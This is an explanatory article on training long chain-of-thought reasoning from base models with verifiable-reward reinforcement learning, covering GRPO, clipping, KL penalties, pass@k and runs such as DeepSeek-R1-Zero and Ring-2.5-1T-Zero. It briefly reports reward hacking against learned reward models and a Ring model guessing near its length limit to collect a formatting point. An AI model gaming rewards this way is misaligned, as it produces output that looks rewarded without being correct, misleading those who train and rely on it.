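# Training long chain-of-thought reasoning from a base model with reinforcement learning: how it emerges, what it costs and when it pays

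## Base models, checkable rewards and the training loop

A large language model first learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), developers then give it problems whose answers a program can check, and adjust the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Models trained this way tend to write long stretches of working before they answer, in which they check results and abandon approaches. Developers usually prepare a model for RLVR by training it to imitate worked solutions. Some skip this step and start from a base model, which has only been trained to predict text. This makes it easier to see what the rewards contribute.

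### What a base model does with a mathematics problem

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a digit or a comma. For any sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. To produce text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Pre-training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, over a huge body of text so that the token that actually follows at each position becomes more probable. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. One example is DeepSeek-V3-Base, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, all from web pages and e-books, according to its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

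Pre-training does not mark a question as something to be answered. A base model may continue "What is 17 × 24?" with the answer, or with a second exercise, as on an exercise sheet. It may also keep writing after it has given the answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) describe how Codex, an OpenAI model trained to predict public code, would finish the Python function they wanted and then write more functions, so they cut the output wherever a new definition began.

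A prompt can make a solution the most likely continuation. DeepSeek's researchers wrapped each problem in a few lines describing a conversation in which an assistant thinks and then answers, with separate tags around the thinking and the answer. They deliberately gave no advice on how to think.

The chain-of-thought is the text between the problem and the final answer. Writing it helps because the model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token. A calculation too big for one token can be spread over fifty, each using the results already written. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, measured the effect on addition with GPT-J, a base model with six billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the model got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, even with worked examples in the prompt. On sums of up to five digits, accuracy reached 76.3% when the model was trained to give the total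 directly, and 89.5% when it was trained on column-by-column working that it had generated itself. Today's reasoning models write much longer chains, running to thousands of tokens.

### Imitating solutions and rewarding answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues pre-training on chosen examples, in this case problems with written solutions. It trains the model to reproduce each solution by raising the probability of each token in turn, so an arbitrary choice of wording counts as much as the decisive step.

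In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempt at a solution, a program scores it, and the update raises or lowers the probability of what the model wrote. The score is the only information from outside the model. DeepSeek's researchers preferred this because human solutions often leave out the reflection and verification that went into finding them, so imitating those solutions gives a model no examples of either. However, a score carries very little information, and RL can only strengthen something the model already writes at least occasionally.

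Fine-tuning a model on its own correct attempts is closely related to reinforcement learning. Zelikman and colleagues had the model attempt many problems, fine-tuned it on the attempts that ended in the correct answer, and repeated the process. They pointed out that this approximates the policy gradient, a standard RL method that multiplies the gradient of each attempt's log-probability by its reward. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, wrong attempts contribute nothing to the update, so training does not directly make them less likely.

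### The checker

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, wrote the reward for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ as

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 10, though 1 is more usual. For school mathematics, their program compared the last number in the response with the stored answer. DeepSeek's checkers looked for a final answer in a fixed place, such as inside a box, and ran submitted code against test cases. DeepSeek also gave an equally weighted reward to responses that put their reasoning inside the tags. It left mathematical proofs out of its training set because it had no reliable way to grade them. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) gave partial credit for code, rewarding a program with the fraction of tests it passed, or with nothing if it failed to compile or ran for more than five seconds.

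The alternative to a checker is a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which responses people prefer. Over long training, a language model tends to start producing poor text that the reward model still scores highly, a failure called reward hacking. DeepSeek did not use reward models on its reasoning problems for this reason. Lambert and colleagues added a reward model's score to the verifiable reward and got noisier, worse results than with the verifiable reward alone.

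A checker scores only the final answer, so it gives full marks to faulty reasoning that reaches the right number and none to a sound argument with a slip in the last line. DeepSeek's science questions offered four to eight options, so a blind guess would be right between an eighth and a quarter of the time. Zelikman and colleagues assumed that reasoning which leads to correct answers is better on average, and RLVR still relies on that assumption.

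### One training step

RLVR repeats one short cycle. The settings below are those of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model DeepSeek trained directly from its base model.

1. Draw a batch of problems, 32 for each update.
2. Have the current model write a group of complete responses, or rollouts, to each problem. DeepSeek used 16 per problem, so 512 in all, each with room for 32,768 tokens at first and twice that later.
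3. Run the checker on every rollout and record its reward.
4. Compare each reward with the others in its group. The result is the rollout's advantage.
5. Change the weights so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in the others less so.
6. Go back to the first step with the changed model.

The last step distinguishes the cycle from training on a fixed dataset, because the text the model learns from changes as the model does. In practice, that text can come from a slightly earlier version of the model. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches, so by the final batch the weights had been updated fifteen times since the model wrote the text.

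### Advantages

DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for steps 4 and 5, an algorithm its researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard is PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). As applied to language models, PPO needs a second network, the value model, which predicts the final reward from any point in a response. The value model is usually about as big as the language model. Predicting the reward is also hard when it arrives only at the end, and harder still when a response may later retract an earlier claim.

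GRPO drops the value model and uses the group as the yardstick. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Take 8 rollouts of which 2 are correct, with rewards of 1 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each correct rollout gets $(1-0.25)/0.433\approx+1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0-0.25)/0.433\approx-0.58$. The two positive values and the six negative ones cancel exactly. (Software that divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54 instead.)

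| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A rare success or a rare failure gets an advantage of large magnitude. In the top and bottom rows, every reward equals the mean, so there is no learning signal and the formula gives 0/0. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage zero, while *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong rollout.

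These empty groups are common on hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 contains no success 85% of the time, and a group of 64 contains none 53% of the time. The computing used for those rollouts produces no training signal from the reward. Zelikman and colleagues met the same obstacle when their loop stopped solving new problems. They gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training.

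GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If the model makes a wrong turn, corrects it and reaches the right answer, the wrong turn gains probability along with the correction. Training can separate the two only over many rollouts, as the same wrong turn shows up more often in failures. DeepSeekMath also tests scoring each reasoning step separately, but that requires a learned reward model, with the weaknesses already described.

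GRPO's advantages over PPO are mostly lower memory use and convenience. When DeepSeek compared the two on competition mathematics with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse at its default setting but nearly caught up after the researchers tuned a single parameter.

### The clipped objective

The update itself maximises the following quantity, averaged over problems and groups:

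$$J(\theta)=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big]$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $q$ for the problem and $o_i$ for the $i$-th rollout, which is $|o_i|$ tokens long. Its $t$-th token is $o_{i,t}$, and the tokens before that are $o_{i,<t}$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model under training, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the frozen copy that generated the rollouts. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ measures how much more or less probable a token has become since it was generated. The clip function limits that ratio to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. The last term, $\beta D_{i,t}$, is the KL penalty. Versions of the formula differ in how they average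 over tokens, which affects how long the responses grow.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token in a correct rollout had a probability of 0.30 when the model wrote it. Raising that probability increases the objective until the probability reaches 0.36, where the ratio is 1.2. Above that, the clipped value is constant and the token stops contributing to the update. A token in a wrong rollout that also started at 0.30 stops contributing once its probability falls to 0.24. If other updates have lowered the probability of the token in the correct rollout to 0.20, the minimum is the unclipped value, so training can still raise the probability again. Clipping keeps one batch of increasingly stale rollouts from moving the model too far. When there is only one update per batch of rollouts, as in DeepSeekMath, the ratio is always 1 and clipping has no effect.

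Because the limit is on a ratio, it restricts rare tokens most. A token with a probability of 0.01 can reach only 0.012 before its contribution stops, which slows the growth of unusual but useful moves such as going back to check a result. NVIDIA's researchers therefore used separate limits, 0.2 for decreases and 0.4 for increases. DeepSeek's researchers set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in the first RL stage of the released R1 model. They found that a low value cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a high one risked instability.

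### The KL penalty and entropy

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. In GRPO it compares the model under training with a reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood at the start. The implementation estimates it token by token:

$$D=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

If the two models give a token the same probability, $D$ is 0. If the reference model gives it 0.5 and the trained model 0.25, $D$ is $2-0.693-1\approx0.31$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty.

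The penalty preserves the model's existing abilities. Lambert and colleagues found that when they lowered $\beta$ and let the model drift further, its average score across a broad set of tests usually fell. But a long chain-of-thought is a large departure from the reference, and many researchers have weakened or removed the penalty. DeepSeekMath set $\beta$ to 0.04. DeepSeek-R1-Zero set it to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. *AgentMath*, *Reasoning Curriculum* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omit the penalty. NVIDIA's researchers accept that removing it often suits base models, but they kept a very small penalty, 0.0001, because they started from a model that already wrote coherent chains of reasoning.

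Entropy measures the variety in the model's choices. For next-token probabilities $p_1,p_2,\dots$ it is $-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. RL tends to lower entropy because it keeps raising the probability of whatever has worked. A fall to very low entropy early in training is called entropy collapse. It is particularly harmful in GRPO because nearly identical rollouts are nearly always all correct or all incorrect, and such groups provide no learning signal. Sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the probabilities before each draw, only delayed the decline in NVIDIA's runs.

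### Counting successes with pass@k

The usual measure of a reasoning model is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. Running exactly $k$ attempts and looking for a success gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number $n$, counted the $c$ correct ones, and computed the share of all possible $k$-sized selections that contain at least one success:

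$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

They then averaged over problems. With the 8 rollouts from before, 2 of them correct, pass@1 is 0.25. There are 70 ways to choose four rollouts from the eight and 15 ways to choose four from the six wrong ones, so pass@4 is $1-15/70\approx0.79$. The shortcut $1-(1-0.25)^4$ gives 0.68, but Chen and colleagues showed that it is biased. The bias shrinks with more samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with 50 correct samples out of 200, where pass@10 is 0.948 by the exact formula and 0.944 by the shortcut.

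With rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward during training is pass@1 on the training problems. Models with the same pass@1 can still differ widely in pass@k. One model might solve half of a test's problems every time and the other half never, while another solves every problem on half its attempts. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but at $k=8$ the first is still at 0.5 and the second is above 0.99. This is why the dispute over whether RL adds ability is largely about pass@k at high $k$.

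Pass@k also depends on sampling settings. For one mid-sized version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because extra attempts help only if they differ. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, even if the user can't tell which one. Codex solved 28.8% of its programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred, but a user could not have obtained that improvement without the unit tests to identify the correct samples.

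### What "from scratch" means

In work on reasoning models, training "from scratch", also called zero RL, means starting RL from a base model without first fine-tuning it on reasoning examples. It does not mean starting from random weights, which could hardly work because a model that produces noise would never reach a correct answer to reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero therefore qualifies, even though its base model was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-R1 does not, because its developers first fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. The DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3 models don't qualify either, since both went through supervised fine-tuning before RL, and neither does NVIDIA's run, which started from a small model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

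### Early history

The method came together between 2022 and early 2025, in systems that are now of historical interest. STaR showed in 2022 that a model could improve by training on its own filtered reasoning. GPT-J reached 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions this way, about level with a fine-tuned model thirty times its size. DeepSeekMath introduced GRPO in February 2024, still with a learned reward model, and raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on the MATH set of competition problems. OpenAI announced o1 that September, and *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented it as the product of large-scale RL on chains of thought. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that accuracy kept rising with both more RL and more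 computation per answer, but gave no recipe. Lambert and colleagues coined the name RLVR in November for a final stage after SFT and preference training. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a recipe along with R1 and R1-Zero. R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same competition during RL, with no training on reasoning examples between pre-training and RL.

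## What happens when RL starts from a base model

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, which took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek described the run in a January 2025 preprint. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported the same main results in *Nature* that September.

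Most of the improvement came on hard problems. On the three easiest of the five levels in the MATH set, accuracy soon reached 90–95% and stayed there, while on level 5 it rose from about 55% to 90%. R1-Zero also scored 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, above the released R1's 71.5%.

Responses grew steadily longer during the run, and both length and accuracy jumped when the researchers doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the growth entirely to the model's own adaptation, but the jump suggests that the length limit also affected it.

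In the best-known passage from the run, an intermediate version of the model was trying to solve $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$. It squared the equation twice, reached a fourth-degree polynomial and then wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It went back to the original equation and started again with the same algebra, and the published excerpt ends soon afterwards. The passage is good evidence that the model had begun to interrupt and restart its own work, but it doesn't show a restart correcting a mistake.

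The researchers also counted ten words that suggest reflection, chosen by three people and including "wait", "mistake", "check" and "however". The count rose five- to sevenfold over the run. "Wait" hardly appeared in early training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Longer responses contain more of most words, so length alone could explain part of the overall rise. The spikes in "wait" also came at about the time the length limit doubled.

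R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one response. The model also followed instructions poorly, meeting all of a prompt's requirements 46.6% of the time on the IFEval test, compared with 83.3% for R1. The first version of R1, which had the extra fine-tuning on readable examples, scored 71.7% on IFEval but only 59.0% on the AIME. Further rounds of training raised the AIME score to 79.8%.

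The released R1's conversational tone comes from rewritten training examples, not from RL on a base model. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or use no pronoun at all. Human annotators rewrote some of its reasoning in a more natural style, a language model did the same for more of it, and DeepSeek trained R1 on the results. DeepSeek's researchers warn that R1's vivid reasoning style mainly reflects their own engineering.

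### Open replications on smaller models

DeepSeek's result left open whether much smaller models would behave the same way. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. It used PPO instead of GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, no separate reward for format and no KL penalty. Each step used 128 problems from a training set of about 129,000, with 64 rollouts per problem. The largest model trained for 1,100 steps, then for another 100 on about 13,000 problems that it had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts.

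That model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 48.1% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47.0% for DeepSeek's own zero RL run from the same base model. Hu and colleagues stress that they needed only a tenth as many steps, but their steps were much larger. They sampled about 9.8 million responses in 1,200 steps of 8,192 rollouts. If DeepSeek took ten times as many steps at 512 rollouts each, it sampled fewer, about 6.1 million.

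The same recipe gave much lower AIME scores on smaller models: 17.9% with 7 billion parameters, 3.5% with 1.5 billion and 1.0% with 0.5 billion. Reward and response length rose during training at all four sizes, although the 32-billion-parameter model's response length fluctuated while its reward kept climbing. Around step 680 of one run, reward and length both began to rise faster. The researchers compared outputs from before and after that point and found more pronounced reflection in the later ones, but they had no explanation for the change.

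All of these models came from one family, which could be unusual. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore ran GRPO on ten base models from several developers, with the same training settings. They trained each model on roughly 8,000 school and competition problems, matched in difficulty to its existing ability, and rewarded only correct answers. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics tests.

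| Base model | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-v0.1-7B | 5.3 | 18.6 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 22.0 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 | 29.2 | 17.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 | 49.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1 | 20.9 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5 | 36.1 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 | 55.2 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 59.5 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 43.2 | 56.8 | 13.6 |
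| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 | 61.9 | 16.0 |

Every model improved. The scores before and after training are not quite comparable, because Zeng and colleagues mostly scored the base models by always taking the most probable token and the trained models by random sampling, but most of the gains are probably too large for this difference to explain.

Responses grew notably longer in nine of the ten runs. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had the largest gain in accuracy, so a model can improve a great deal without writing more. Length can also grow for bad reasons. Mistral-v0.1-7B's responses often ran into the length limit, and many were gibberish in several languages. DeepSeek-Math-7B's growth was healthier, with responses going from around 300 tokens to over 1,200 in 80 training iterations and few hitting the limit.

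To find out what the extra text contained, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o label responses to olympiad problems for four behaviours: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and enumerating cases. They chose this over counting words such as "wait", which they found only weakly related to actual checking. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% of responses to about 50%. In one example, the trained model substituted its solution back into the original expression, found that it failed and tried another possibility. Verification and enumeration increased three- to fourfold in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models already showed these behaviours before RL and changed little. Most early replications used Qwen2.5, so researchers who saw a Qwen model checking its work after RL could easily have mistaken a behaviour the base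 model already had for an effect of the training.

DAPO, another open recipe from March 2025, modified GRPO by using separate clipping limits and filtering out groups whose rollouts are all right or all wrong. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared DAPO with plain GRPO, starting from the same 104-billion-parameter base model. DAPO increased reward and response length faster, but training was less stable.

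### Ring-2.5-1T-Zero

That comparison was part of preparations for a much larger run. In July 2026 Tang and colleagues, from the Chinese company Ant Group and several universities, reported zero RL on Ling-2.5-1T-Base, which has a trillion parameters and uses 63 billion per token. They also trained Ling-2.5-flash-Base, which has 104 billion and uses 7.4 billion. The experiments ran on 320 H200 GPUs, with 16 rollouts per problem. Training had four stages:

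1. **First RL stage.** The researchers trained the base model with a small KL penalty and a loss that gives long responses more weight. They allowed 4,000 tokens per response at first and doubled the limit every 800 steps, up to 64,000. They also moved from easier to harder problems.
2. **Self-distillation.** The trained model answered each problem several times. The researchers kept its shortest correct response, had the model cut any passages it judged redundant, and fine-tuned the original base model on what was left.
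3. **Second RL stage.** They resumed RL from the fine-tuned model, removed the KL penalty and averaged the loss within each response, so that length no longer increased a response's weight.
4. **Third RL stage.** They sorted problems into three levels of difficulty, with limits of 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, and gave each level its own instruction. Users can then choose how long the model reasons by including that instruction in the prompt.

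Strictly speaking, only the first stage was zero RL. The later stages started from a model fine-tuned on reasoning examples, though an earlier version of the same model wrote them. The process also used an outside language model to compare each response with the reference answer once the problems became too hard to grade by fixed rules.

The researchers averaged accuracy over 64 attempts at each problem. HMMT is a student competition run by Harvard and MIT, and IMOAnswerBench consists of olympiad-level problems with short answers.

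| Stage | AIME 2026 (%) | HMMT Feb. 2026 (%) | IMOAnswerBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First RL stage | 84.2 | 66.2 | 59.3 |
| Self-distillation | 88.1 | 71.2 | 63.8 |
| Second RL stage | 92.5 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| Third RL stage, high mode | 91.4 | 78.4 | 72.7 |
| Third RL stage, medium mode | 90.8 | 74.1 | 70.8 |
| Third RL stage, low mode | 68.8 | 52.5 | 54.1 |

Leading models of the time scored higher than Ring on the 2026 AIME, with GPT-5.5 at 98.3%. But Ring's first stage alone reached 89.1% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero.

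Self-distillation added 3.9 points on the 2026 AIME even though the model learned only from its own filtered output, much as in STaR. The second RL stage added another 4.4 points on the AIME and 8.9 on IMOAnswerBench. The final stage added control over response length but slightly reduced accuracy. The high mode scored 91.4% on the AIME, down from 92.5% after the second stage, a difference of a third of a problem on a 30-problem exam. But the high mode ran with an extended context window, and the second-stage model scored 93.2% with the same extension, so the loss was larger than the first comparison suggests. Tang and colleagues attribute it to a shortage of very long training examples and interference between the three modes. The medium mode may be the more useful result, because it came within a point of the high mode on the AIME while using 8,085 tokens per response instead of 20,817.

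After 5,200 steps of the first stage, the smaller model had reached 71.7% on the 2024 AIME, while the trillion-parameter model had passed 89% after 3,600. Tang and colleagues conclude that scale makes zero RL more efficient. That holds per training step, but the larger model uses about 8.5 times as many parameters for each token, so each step takes far more compute.

### Why training became unstable

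The first stage was designed to make rare tokens more probable quickly. GRPO's clipping works against this, since it restricts rare tokens most. Tang and colleagues instead kept every token in the update and capped only its weight, an approach called CISPO that the company MiniMax had introduced in 2025. Leaving out the KL penalty, token $t$ of rollout $i$ adds the following to the quantity that training maximises:

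$$w_{i,t}\,A_i\log p_{i,t},\qquad w_{i,t}=\min(\rho_{i,t},\,5)$$

Here $p_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability, and the update treats the weight $w_{i,t}$ as a constant. Suppose a token in a correct rollout had a probability of 0.001 when the model generated it and now has 0.0015. With a clipping limit of 0.2, GRPO would have dropped the token from the update once its probability passed 0.0012. CISPO keeps it and gives it a weight of 1.5.

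In tests on the 104-billion-parameter model, CISPO learned fastest, followed by DAPO and then GRPO. CISPO was also the most prone to entropy collapse, again followed by DAPO and then GRPO. A fourth method, GSPO, kept entropy high but did little to lengthen responses.

Much of the instability came from a mismatch between the software that generated rollouts and the software that computed updates. Large RL runs usually use separate programs for these tasks, and the generation program is built for speed. Ring used SGLang for generation and Megatron for training. Given the same weights and text, the two produce slightly different probabilities because they round and order their calculations differently.

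These differences are small, but exponentiation magnifies them. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and exponentiates the logits to get probabilities. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, a logit near 20 can only be stored to the nearest 0.125, so rounding can shift it by up to 0.0625. A shift of that size changes the probability of a rare token by about 6%. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ then moves away from 1 even if the model has not changed, and the update treats the discrepancy as a real change.

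In the researchers' baseline, both probabilities in the ratio came from the generation software. The gap between the two programs widened until entropy fell to zero and the reward crashed, all within about 800 steps. An existing remedy called IcePop, which limits extreme ratios, postponed the collapse to around step 2,700. The solution that lasted was to divide the training program's current probability by the generation program's original one:

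$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{Megatron}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{SGLang}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}$$

This compares the model being updated with the one that wrote the text, including any difference in software. The researchers also switched to 32-bit precision for the two calculations that involve exponentials, which produce the attention weights and the final token probabilities.

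Removing the KL penalty from the first stage caused a similar failure, in which the gap widened, entropy collapsed and reward then crashed. Hu and colleagues, however, had found that their 7-billion-parameter model did best without any KL term. The two results may not conflict, because Hu and colleagues made only one update to the model per batch of rollouts and used ordinary clipping, whereas Tang and colleagues made several updates per batch and let rare tokens keep contributing. Tang and colleagues also dropped the penalty in the second RL stage, after self-distillation had narrowed the gap between the two programs. A KL penalty is probably most useful when other settings make training more aggressive, though neither group tested that directly.

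The groups also differed over format rewards. Zeng and colleagues found that strict formatting rules hurt base models that struggle to follow instructions, because a correct answer in the wrong format earns nothing. But when Tang and colleagues required only tags around the reasoning, the model appended endless garbled text after its answer while the reward stayed flat. They fixed this with a stricter rule that the response must stop after a closing answer tag.

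### The behaviours reported in Ring

Tang and colleagues describe five behaviours that the trillion-parameter model developed without a reward aimed at them.

- **Structured formatting.** The model divides its work into numbered steps with headings.
- **Self-verification.** Asked for the volume of liquid in a horizontal cylindrical tank, it found the answer by integration and then checked it against a standard formula.
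- **Parallel reasoning.** It tries several methods on one problem and compares the results.
- **Anthropomorphism.** It writes remarks such as "brain fart" on noticing a possible error, or "wing it" before a guess. The researchers trace these to internet forums in the pre-training data.
- **Context anxiety.** This is the researchers' name for abandoning a long derivation and guessing, apparently as the model nears its length limit.

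The examples are less impressive than their labels. In one, the model is asked to count the triangles in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal drawn. It gives up and guesses 20, which counts only the smallest. The correct answer is 110, because every triangle needs the diagonal, one of 11 horizontal lines and one of 11 vertical lines, and 11 of the 121 pairs of lines cross on the diagonal and form no triangle. In the example of parallel reasoning, a bride steps towards a church for each of 10 red roses and away for each of 10 white ones, drawn in random order. The model first writes that she must get 10 steps ahead to enter, which would have a probability of 1 in 184,756. It then answers 10/11, the probability that she is ever one step ahead, and writes that several approaches confirm it.

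The larger weakness is that Tang and colleagues illustrate these behaviours with selected examples and don't report how often each one occurs in either the trained model or the base model. Zeng and colleagues' before-and-after rates are stronger evidence, even though they come from much smaller models.

Ring seems to have avoided R1-Zero's poor readability. A language model acting as judge preferred Ring's reasoning to that of four other recent models. On AIME problems that all five solved, Ring used 6,368 tokens on average, less than half as many as any of the others. But self-distillation had selected short responses and trimmed them, so rewarding correct answers can't explain all of the conciseness.

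### What "emergent" can mean

Researchers call these behaviours emergent, but the word can stand for claims of very different strength.

The least demanding claim is that nothing in the reward targeted the behaviour, which anyone can test by reading the reward function. The claim holds for verification in most of these experiments, where models got no reward for checking their work but did it more often because it led to more correct answers. The 104-billion-parameter Ring model is an exception, because Tang and colleagues had to add a hand-designed reward to get structured formatting and self-verification from it. Guessing near the length limit is a borderline case, because Ring's reward gave one point for a correct answer and one for proper formatting. A wrong guess in the right format therefore earned a point, while an unfinished derivation earned none.

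A stronger claim, that the behaviour was absent from the base model, is hard to establish by sampling. If a behaviour doesn't appear in 1,000 responses, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million rollouts, so a behaviour that the base model showed once in 100,000 responses would have appeared about 53 times even if its rate had never risen. RL could therefore reinforce a behaviour that researchers would easily miss when testing the base model.

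The remaining possibility is that the behaviour was rare and RL made it common. This can still produce text that the base model would practically never write. Suppose a base model has an independent 5% chance of checking its work at each of ten points in a solution. The chance that it checks at all ten is about 1 in 10 trillion. RL can reach such solutions gradually, by rewarding those with one check, which makes those with two more likely, and continuing from there. Whether the result counts as new depends on whether one is counting single checks or whole chains of reasoning.

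During RL, the share of Mistral-Small-24B's responses that included verification rose from almost none to about half. This could happen whether the base model never verified its answers or did so only rarely. To find out which, researchers have to sample the base model much more heavily and examine the text it was trained on.

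## Why the responses get longer

Responses can get longer during training because the model checks its results or restarts problems more often. The formula that turns rewards into updates can also push responses to be longer. Researchers have tended to treat longer responses as a sign of better reasoning because of the first effect, but both appear as the same rising line on a training chart.

### When extra length earns reward

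If longer attempts at a problem succeed more often than shorter ones, more of the positive advantages go to long attempts and RL makes the responses longer. Whether longer attempts succeed more often depends partly on the problems. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. The model's responses got shorter when it trained on questions about charts, diagrams and science, but grew when the researchers added mathematics problems that needed more complex reasoning.

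Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, measured how accuracy changes with response length. They trained three small models repeatedly with length penalties of different strengths, so that otherwise similar models wrote responses of very different lengths. On the 2025 AIME, their hardest mathematics test, accuracy rose with length across almost the whole range, from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. On the 2024 AIME, the same base model did best at a moderate length, scoring 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, compared with 19.5% with more than 12,000 when trained without a penalty.

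To explain the decline, the researchers sampled many answers to each problem and checked the most common one. As responses got longer, the most common answer was right on more problems, but a growing share of the samples gave some other answer. Longer reasoning can therefore make a majority vote more accurate even as it makes a single answer less accurate. Training rewards single attempts, so if accuracy were the only influence, length should have stopped growing near the point where single answers were most accurate. The training problems may favour longer responses than the 2024 AIME does, but a bias in the loss would also produce the overshoot.

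### How the loss weights each token

GRPO's objective averages over the tokens in each response before it averages over responses. Leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and the shared factor $1/G$, every token in response $i$ gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}.$$

If two wrong answers of 500 and 5,000 tokens each have an advantage of −1, dividing by length gives their tokens weights of $-1/500=-0.002$ and $-1/5000=-0.0002$. Training therefore discourages each token of the longer answer only a tenth as strongly. For right answers, the same division favours the shorter one.

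A sample-level loss averages the token terms within each response. A token-level loss gives every token in the group the same weight, either by adding the terms or by dividing them all by the same number. A correct answer of 5,000 tokens then has ten times the total weight of a correct answer of 500.

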